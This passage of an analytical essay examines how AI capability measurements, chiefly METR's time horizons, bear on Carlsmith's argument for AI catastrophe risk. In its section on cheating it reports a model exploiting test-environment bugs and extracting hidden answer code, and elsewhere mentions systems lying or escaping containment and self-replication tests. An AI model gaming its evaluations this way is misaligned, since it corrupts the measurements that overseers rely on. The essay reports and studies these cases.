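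Evidence for a premise can multiply the total probability by at most one divided by the starting credence in that premise. For the capability premise, this limit is 1.25 for the superforecasters, whose final median was 80%, and 10 for David Wallace, who gave it 10%. Carlsmith's credence is 40% for both premise 3 and premise 5, so evidence about either could multiply his total by as much as 2.5. A decisive result about the difficulty of building safe systems (premise 3) could therefore change his total more than one about capability.

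A factor of 1.54 is also small compared with the variation in Carlsmith's own central estimate, which he said ranged from about 1% to 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were salient to him.

The bound is much looser for a near deadline. A credence of 3.1% for 2030 could rise by a factor of up to 32, but an argument about 2030 would also need new credences for the later premises.

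Large increases should also be rare. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith) argues that people should take foreseeable progress into account before it happens. A consistent forecaster's credence today equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by their probabilities, so the chance of it ever doubling is at most 50%, and of it ever growing tenfold at most 10%. Someone who gives 3.1% for 2030 should see at most a 9% chance of ever reaching 34.2%, since 3.1 ÷ 34.2 ≈ 0.09. If forecasters often made increases that large, we should suspect that their original distributions were wrong.

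A modest increase can be quite likely, however. On Carlsmith's 2021 figures, the capability premise has a 65% chance of proving true, which would raise his total to 7.9% if nothing else changed, and a 35% chance of proving false, which would reduce it to zero. The weighted average is his original 5.1%. He could expect to become more worried in the likelier case without having made any mistake beforehand. The essay says the same of people who face a small risk that depends on a likely event.

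### Whether an early arrival makes the later premises more probable

The main weakness of the 1.54 limit is that it assumes the other five credences do not change. Carlsmith's credence for premise 3 allowed fifty years for alignment work, and an APS system in 2030 would leave little of that time.

Early arrival could also give researchers and governments less time to act between the first serious warning shots and the arrival of highly capable systems. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" for cases in which people catch relatively weak systems lying, breaking out of contained environments or gaining unauthorised access to resources. He gives such warnings as a reason premise 4 might be false, so less time to learn from them should raise his 65% for that premise.

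If APS systems became possible earlier, the probability of catastrophe by 2070 would also rise, even if the systems were no more dangerous. All six premises carry the date 2070, so people must deploy the systems, and the systems must do the damage, before then. There would be hardly any time for this if the systems became possible in 2068, compared with four decades if they became possible in 2030.

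These are good reasons to think that timing matters, but each has limits. The concern about warning shots is mainly about how quickly AI moves from weak to dangerous, not when it does so. A sudden jump in 2060 might leave less time to react than gradual progress ending in 2032. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that even aggressive forecasts of AGI may be compatible with a gradual rise in capability afterwards. A test result showing rapid growth may be evidence of both an early arrival and a fast transition, but we should not assume that one implies the other.

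People also don't always use the extra time well. Carlsmith gives the example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later. If AI safety followed a similar course, an additional twenty years might lower the later credences only a little.

Timelines can also affect how much evidence present-day systems and conditions provide about future risks, as Carlsmith remarks. An APS system built in 2029 would probably have much in common with the models researchers study now, so today's successes and failures in alignment would bear directly on premise 3, but a system built in 2065 might work quite differently. Conditions would have changed too, and *Broad timelines* lists geopolitics, technology, employment and public opinion among the things that could be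 very different by 2035 or later.

If arrival is early, reassuring results from current models should lower the later credences more than they would if arrival were late, and alarming results should raise them more. But researchers would also collect fewer results before the important decisions.

The next table shows how much this could matter by letting the probability of catastrophe by 2070 depend on when APS systems arrive. Its values are illustrative. All three rows give a similar total probability when the median arrival time is 20 years, so they differ mainly in how strongly the risk depends on timing.

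| Dependence on timing | Risk if arrival is by 2030 | Risk if arrival is 2031–2040 | Risk if arrival is 2041–2070 | Total risk, 20-year median | Total risk, 5-year median | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% | 5.4% | 6.7% | 1.2 times |
| Moderate | 15% | 10% | 6% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 1.8 times |
| Strong | 30% | 12% | 4% | 5.7% | 15.5% | 2.7 times |

With moderate dependence, the shorter median multiplies the total by 1.8, which is more than the supposed maximum of 1.54. The capability premise contributes a factor of 1.23, and the later premises contribute the remaining factor of about 1.45. So a test result that changes only the expected date can matter a good deal to the argument's conclusion, even when it barely changes the probability of the capability premise for 2070.

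How much the arrival date matters depends on how quickly the risk falls with each extra year before arrival, which capability tests do not measure. Using test results in the full argument therefore requires separate credences in the later premises for early and late arrival, and a distribution over arrival dates to weight them. A single probability of arrival by 2070 is not enough, because the same figure is consistent with both early and late arrival.

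## Reading a task-horizon measurement and its errors

A forecaster who wants to base an arrival distribution on measurements will probably start with METR's time horizons. Each horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to do them and what curve METR fitted to the results. For the newest models, these factors can change the estimate severalfold.

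### From task results to a horizon

METR's current series, Time Horizon 1.1, uses 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR sets each task's length. METR times software engineers on the task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Successful times of one hour and four hours, for example, give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid times, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

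METR then launches six runs per task in which an AI agent works without help. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail, and human reviewers check runs that look like cheating.

METR fits a logistic curve to these results, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, gives the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR (2026). Written as odds, it is:

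odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that twenty similar tasks don't count as twenty separate tests.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The odds fall by a factor of 16 as task length rises by a factor of 16, so β is 1. The odds at one hour therefore equal h ÷ 1, so h, the 50% horizon, is four hours.

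The horizon for any other success probability p is h × ((1 − p) ÷ p)^(1/β). At 80% this is 4 × 0.25, or one hour, as it should be. At 90% it is 4 ÷ 9 hours, or about 27 minutes.

METR's curve for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6 and the curve is shallow. It gives the model an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 40-hour task, but METR has no 40-hour tasks to check the second figure against.

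The 12 hours describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

### Current readings and their intervals

The figure for Opus 4.6 includes a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent models' figures by up to 20%.

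METR gives most horizons a 95% interval, calculated by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. In the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction, METR put GPT-5 at 214 minutes (interval 117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (170 to 729). In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, warned against reading such figures precisely. The estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, and he wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but he still saw little sense in caring whether a model was 10% or 20% ahead.

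For Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, METR reports a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR tested an early version, which Barry says seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched in April 2026. A forecaster should use the whole interval, since 16 hours is neither a central estimate nor a firm minimum.

All these readings come from Time Horizon 1.1. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which has longer tasks, still shows some capabilities improving exponentially. Before comparing a horizon from the new tasks with an older one, we should check that METR ran both models on the same tasks. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes came mainly from the different tasks and random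 variation between runs, while new testing software contributed relatively little.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours.

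A 50% horizon is easy to estimate when an agent passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. Once it passes most of the long ones too, the 50% point lies near or beyond the length of the longest tasks in the suite, and the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. METR had already described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026.

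The estimated lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high as well. Barry estimates that 80% of the experts' figures are within a factor of four of the true length. If two tasks each take eight hours and an expert estimates four hours for one and 16 for the other, only the second is counted among the longest tasks. The longest tasks therefore include more overestimates than underestimates, which inflates the horizons of models that pass many of them.

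Saturation matters for the evidence about plateaus in the previous section. If the next few models all scored near 16 hours on this suite, we would learn almost nothing about whether progress had stopped, because the suite could barely detect an improvement.

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, had already pointed out the shortage of tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which that year's leading models were advancing through.

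### When cheating decides the result

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

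| How METR counts attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The middle figure is so uncertain because excluding these attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

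The standard rule probably gives the most useful of the three figures for the capability premise, but it can err on the low side because it marks cheating as failure, and a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempt as a success would credit the model with work it did not do. The cheating is also evidence of a relevant capability, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is a form of hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power. It would be better to record that evidence separately than to include it in a figure about programming.

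### How much the choice of curve matters

Barry reanalysed the results for Opus 4.6 in several reasonable ways. The 80% figures marked "about" and the 50% figure for a shared slope are calculated from percentage changes he reports.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | over 2 h |
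| Same slope (β) for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

In the second row, removing the model's careless failures on short tasks lowers its 50% horizon, even though its record has improved. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly. The fitted curve is therefore shallower, which means it also falls more slowly on long tasks and reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the fitted curve can be steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon.

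The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. He thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

Most of the alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, though the lower estimates generally stay within METR's wide intervals. The shared slope is a strong candidate to replace the standard curve because it best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is much less certain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

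An error of this size is tolerable in a forecast of when models will reach a given capability. If the best horizon doubles about every four months, a figure that is twice too high shifts the forecast date by about four months. The same error matters much more to someone asking whether an existing model can do a full day's work.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used data from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty rises with that time. They found that it rises fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

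The two models both predicted results on task families not used to fit them better than the shared-slope curve did on all 12 measures, although for most individual AI systems the improvement was too small to be statistically clear. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the new curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve, so the finding barely changes current readings.

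Given this finding, part of the apparent progress in horizons from minutes to half an hour may have required only a small gain in ability. Longer horizons could be similarly hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether difficulty will rise steadily beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the underlying systems, whereas if it steepens, real improvement might barely lengthen them.

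Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth of horizons over time, and they assume that the tasks represent real work and that human time is a meaningful measure. They also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, their estimates almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So METR's series may be a good record of relative ability even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

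### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean an 80% chance on a typical one-hour task or an 80% chance on one picked at random. If an agent succeeds 95%, 80% and 5% of the time on three one-hour tasks, its chance is 80% on the task of middle difficulty but only 60% on a random one. One hour is then its 80% horizon for a typical task, but its 80% horizon for a random task must be shorter.

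Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the time horizon for a typical task and for a random task, and found that they differed by about a factor of ten. He argued that METR was reporting something close to the typical-task figure, and that the random-task figure is the one that matters in practice. Kwa replied in the comments that METR's curve uses every attempt at every task near a given length, so the hard tasks already pull it down. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's figures were about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical case, but doubted that its figure represents a random task either.

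Barry agreed that the random task is the right standard, but his model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose lengths are only estimates. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, so it overstates how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss accepted that this could explain the difference, and thought any answer from the public data would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

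An 80% horizon could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten. METR's 80% figure also isn't an independent check on its 50% figure, because the same two numbers, h and β, determine both. Kwa points out that a model that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon because the fitted curve becomes shallower.

Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

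### Whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task

A horizon curve can be read as describing an agent working through one long task, hour by hour, until it makes a fatal mistake. In 2025, Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task, which gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours would complete half of 12-hour tasks and a quarter of 24-hour tasks.

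Such an agent would also complete 80% of tasks lasting just under four hours, whereas the curve for Opus 4.6 falls to 80% at about 70 minutes and then flattens out. Other analysts found similarly shallow curves, and in February 2026 Ord revised his view, concluding that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the first day of a project without failing would be less likely to fail on each later day, which would be important for work that takes weeks.

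Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, not longer versions of them. Ord himself noted in 2025 that averaging over tasks with different failure rates can make a constant risk look like a falling one.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure per hour within each task. Its overall success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 42% on five-hour tasks. Success therefore falls by 27% over the first hour, but the relative drop between four and five hours is only 7%. The drop shrinks because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind of task, not because the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

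A risk that *rises* during each task can produce the same curve if the tasks vary enough in difficulty. Zhao proves this for any curve of METR's type. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, the curve is compatible with falling, constant and rising risk.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. In the example above, two runs at the same one-hour task both succeed 58% of the time, which is also the agent's success rate for a single run at two-hour tasks. These rates always match when the risk is constant, because two one-hour runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-hour run. If both one-hour runs succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, the risk is rising, and if they succeed less often, it is falling.

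Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model. In the original data, the results pointed to rising risk for all five leading models. In the Time Horizon 1.1 data, the results depended on which tasks he included, and none of the ten leading models showed rising risk when he kept only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Its results apply to risk within a task only if a long task resembles a short one that continues, and METR's data cannot show whether this is true. AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting for the paper, and Zhao reports checking the proofs and results personally. The negative result about horizon curves is much more secure than the findings about particular models because it rests on classical mathematics.

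We therefore can't get an agent's reliability on long projects by multiplying hourly success rates. Raising Opus 4.6's 82% success rate on one-hour tasks to the 40th power gives it about a 0.04% chance of completing a 40-hour project, while extending METR's curve gives 33%. Nobody has measured either figure, and they differ only because they rest on different assumptions. We also can't say that an agent halfway through a long task has already passed the part where it was most likely to fail.

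Failures also tend to repeat when a model retries the same task, so retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would solve only about 63% of all the tasks. Across METR's data, all runs of a given model on a given task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

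### What to record with a horizon

- The exact model version, the date of the test and the agent software. Changing only the software moved the horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78 minutes on METR's original tasks.
- The version of the task suite, the number of tasks near or above the reported horizon, and how many of those have measured human times.
- The success probability, and whether it applies to a typical task or a random one.
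- The 95% interval, with a note that METR's intervals leave out errors in task lengths and the choice of curve.
- The type of curve, and whether METR fitted it before or after the correction of 3 March 2026.
- The rule for cheating, the share of attempts it affected and the horizon under other rules.
- The shares of tasks that the model passed every time, sometimes and never.
- The suite's upper limit. For Time Horizon 1.1, any value above 16 hours should go into a forecast as a range.
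- Any control the developer had over publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

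## Allowing for the difference between test tasks and real work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon would describe only how an AI agent performs on METR's tasks. The capability premise is about the tasks on Carlsmith's list, such as engineering, as people do them for a living. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how well test results carry over to real work, which researchers call *external validity*, before treating any horizon as a sign that AI can do the job.

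METR's tasks are easier than most jobs in some respects, because the instructions contain what the agent needs and a program can check the answer. METR also says that a horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do than to what an experienced employee could. If a newcomer needs eight hours for work that an experienced employee does in two, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of the employee's time, which is two doublings less.

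Evaluators often have such doubts about their own results. In the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, a model tries to copy itself to other computers. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60%, but the institute doubted that models would succeed in the real world.

### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and automated tests check whether it works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

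Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the problem.

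The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model tested dates from 2025.

The study is much better evidence that a gap exists than of how the gap is changing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean that the gap is widening. But the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if we count only models that were the best available when they came out.

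### Research with no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Programs can't score open-ended research, so the researchers who wrote the original papers, and knew the questions best, graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

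The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents failed because of poor research judgement. Their first ideas resembled the original authors', but they rejected these ideas after small, weak experiments, and both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers were not good enough, but the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

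Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents would fail. The collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that each paper would get at least a weak acceptance. If that was right and the outcomes were independent, there was a 49% chance that neither would. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. The logs are stronger evidence than the grades because they show how the agents failed, and nearly all the same faults appeared when the team repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

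OpenAI has data on many more tasks. Its researchers give agents real work, and an AI classifier judges whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

When people help agents with real work, the agents' success rate can overstate how often they would have succeeded alone. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of tasks and people intervene in 60% of those successes. The agents then complete 28% of the tasks without help. If every intervention was necessary, their unaided success rate is 28%, but if people stepped in only to save time, it could be as high as 70%. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and probably choose ones that suit the agents.

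### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code that AI produces ends up in finished software. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers with records of who used which AI tools, and compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not.

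Demirer and colleagues put the decline down to stages that people still control, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. In their type of model, with equal weight on code and human effort, the output of a stage is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

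The study measures what people produce with AI, so it doesn't show that AI is a sixth as capable as its coding suggests. Slow human review, for example, isn't evidence that an AI couldn't do the reviewing. But the middle version of the capability premise requires a system that almost fully automates a task such as engineering, and a system that only writes code would leave a large part of that task undone.

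Counts of public releases also miss software that organisations build for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. Nobody checked how reliable the resulting tools were, and purchased software still gained a larger share of US investment.

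### Horizons outside METR's tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. On tests that required using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind.

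Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, an ability doubles three times in five years, compared with 15 times for one that doubles every four months. A fixed correction would be wrong here because the gap grows by 12 doublings over that period.

These levels are out of date, and for some benchmarks METR had to estimate how long people take to do the tasks. None of the nine benchmarks tests persuasion or strategy, although AI has matched experts in some separate tests of persuasion. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field, because developers can cheaply train models on any task that is cheap to run and score.

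*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more occupations. The researchers drew more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of jobs, had 41 language models attempt them, and asked people with experience of the work to rate the answers. Across all models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Carlsmith's standard, the best humans, is higher than any of these, so a forecaster who used the 60% figure for the premise would overstate what the models could do.

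The success rate hardly depended on how long a task takes a person. A tenfold increase in length lowered a 60% success rate by only about 7 percentage points, a much smaller drop than on METR's tasks. Errors in the reported task lengths could hide a steeper decline, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be more than fivefold to explain the difference from METR's results. They suspect the difference comes from the tasks themselves, since METR's mostly have one correct result and theirs often do not.

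Their tasks were also artificial in that each prompt contained all the relevant information, answers could be no longer than 700 words, and the models did not have to open files or deal with other people. The study also left out tasks for which GPT-4 predicted that AI would cut the time needed by less than 10%. So the high success rates on long tasks do not show that AI could manage the long projects in Carlsmith's examples.

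### When tests make AI look worse

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that correct patches can fail tests from open-source projects, because developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 problems that had failed the SWE-bench tests, and found acceptable patches for only one problem. This error therefore seems small on SWE-bench Verified, though 27 problems is a small sample.

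Poor tools can hide more of an agent's ability. OSWorld, a paper that introduced a computer-use test, attributes 75% of the failures in its examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. An agent that knows what to do but misses the button may improve quickly once someone fixes its controls. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people had to repair a bug in the agent software that the agents could not get past. A less careful evaluator might have recorded the agents getting stuck there as a failure at research.

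A small budget also lowers scores if agents run out of time or money on tasks they could have finished. Budget limits do not explain why the papers were rejected, since those agents had money left. In its original horizon study, METR gave agents enough computing power that their scores stopped improving. A suite with too few long tasks has a similar effect, as with METR's measurements above 16 hours.

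Studies of real work can understate the value of AI too. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed developers up, and the raw data probably understate the speedup because some developers declined to take part in the follow-up study, or kept tasks out of it, when they expected AI to make that work faster.

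### Turning a gap into doublings

Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of all tasks of a certain length, and maintainers would accept half of what passes. Its real success rate at that length is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so its odds must triple before it succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplied the odds of success on a given task by about 1.8 on average, so tripling them takes about 1.8 doublings. For Claude Opus 4.6 the factor is only about 1.5, so tripling them takes 2.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the correction is a delay of between 7 and 11 months.

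This calculation assumes that models with longer horizons also write more acceptable patches. If maintainers kept rejecting half of the patches that passed the tests, the real success rate could never exceed 50%, however long the horizon became. Doublings of the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress, as Nguyen and Fithian showed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes.

The method fails where task length has little effect on success. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, the success rate on 90-minute tasks rose only from about 60% to just over 70% in 15 months, even though the task length that leading models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. Two doublings would raise a 60% success rate to 64% on the Mertens curve and to 83% on METR's average curve. For work like this, forecasting the success rate directly is better,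 and Mertens and colleagues also prefer that measure.

### Two ways to enter the correction

A forecaster can require *extra doublings* beyond the threshold before counting the real ability as reached. Alternatively, they can keep the threshold and multiply the probability of reaching it by a *transfer probability*, the probability that a system that reaches the threshold on tests can also do the real work.

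Suppose the best horizon at the end of 2026 is 16 hours. The forecaster's threshold for automating engineering is 2,048 hours (about a year of full-time work), which is seven doublings away. They consider four doubling times equally likely and assume growth does not stop. They add two doublings to allow for the difference between tests and real work.

| Doubling time | Threshold reached on tests (7 doublings) | Real ability reached (9 doublings) |
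|---|---|---|
| 4 months | April 2029 | December 2029 |
| 6 months | June 2030 | June 2031 |
| 8 months | August 2031 | December 2032 |
| 12 months | December 2033 | December 2035 |

Two of the four cases reach the threshold by the end of 2030, but only one reaches the real ability, so the correction halves the probability from 50% to 25%. A transfer probability of 50% would also halve it.

| Correction | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
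|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| Two extra doublings | 25% | 100% |
| Transfer probability of 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Both, for the same gap | 12.5% | 50% |

The last row is a mistake because it adds two doublings and then multiplies by 50%, which deducts the same shortfall twice. Of the two cases that reach the threshold by the end of 2030, the real ability has arrived by then in only one. Adding two doublings therefore already implies a transfer probability of 50% for that deadline.

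The two corrections agree for 2030 but differ greatly for 2040. Adding doublings only delays the date at which AI reaches the capability, while a fixed transfer probability halves the probability for every deadline, however late. That assumes whatever is missing in 2030 will always be missing. Someone who uses a transfer probability should therefore set one for each deadline, such as 50% for 2030 and 90% for 2040 if they expect developers to close most of the gap during the 2030s.

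Adding extra doublings suits a gap that seems likely to close as horizons grow, such as the lag in computer use in 2025. The forecaster doesn't need an exact number and can average over several. If zero, two and six extra doublings are equally likely, the probabilities for 2030 are 50%, 25% and 0%, which again average 25%. If the tests understate ability, for example because the AI had poor tools, the forecaster should subtract doublings instead. A transfer probability is better for an ability that the tests hardly measure, such as knowing when to abandon a research idea, because nobody knows how many doublings it is worth.

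A forecaster can use both adjustments if they cover different gaps. The forecaster might raise the threshold by two doublings because tests accept code that maintainers would reject, then give an 80% chance that a system at that level would have the engineering judgement to run a whole project. The probability for 2030 is then 25% × 80% = 20%. The 80% must apply to systems that have made the two extra doublings. If the progress that improves their code also tends to improve their judgement, the figure should be higher than for a system that had only just reached the original threshold.

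## Turning horizon growth into dated probabilities

A time horizon describes a model on the day METR tests it. To get a dated probability from one, a forecaster also needs a target, meaning a horizon long enough to matter for the capability premise, and a rate of growth. The arithmetic is short:

doublings needed = log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

waiting time = doublings needed × doubling time

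The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the current one. A target of 128 hours is eight times a current horizon of 16 hours, so reaching it takes three doublings, or one year at four months per doubling.

METR's time horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is the natural starting point. Its interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which could move every projected date 0.9 doubling times later or 1.8 doubling times earlier.

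| Target | Human working time | Doublings from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 167 hours | 3.4 |
| Work-year | 2,000 hours | 7.0 |
| 16 work-years | 32,000 hours | 11.0 |

A horizon of sixteen work-years is 192 times as long as one of a work-month, but reaching it takes only about three times as many doublings. The choice of target therefore matters less than the difference in length suggests, though it still matters a great deal.

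### Who proposes which target

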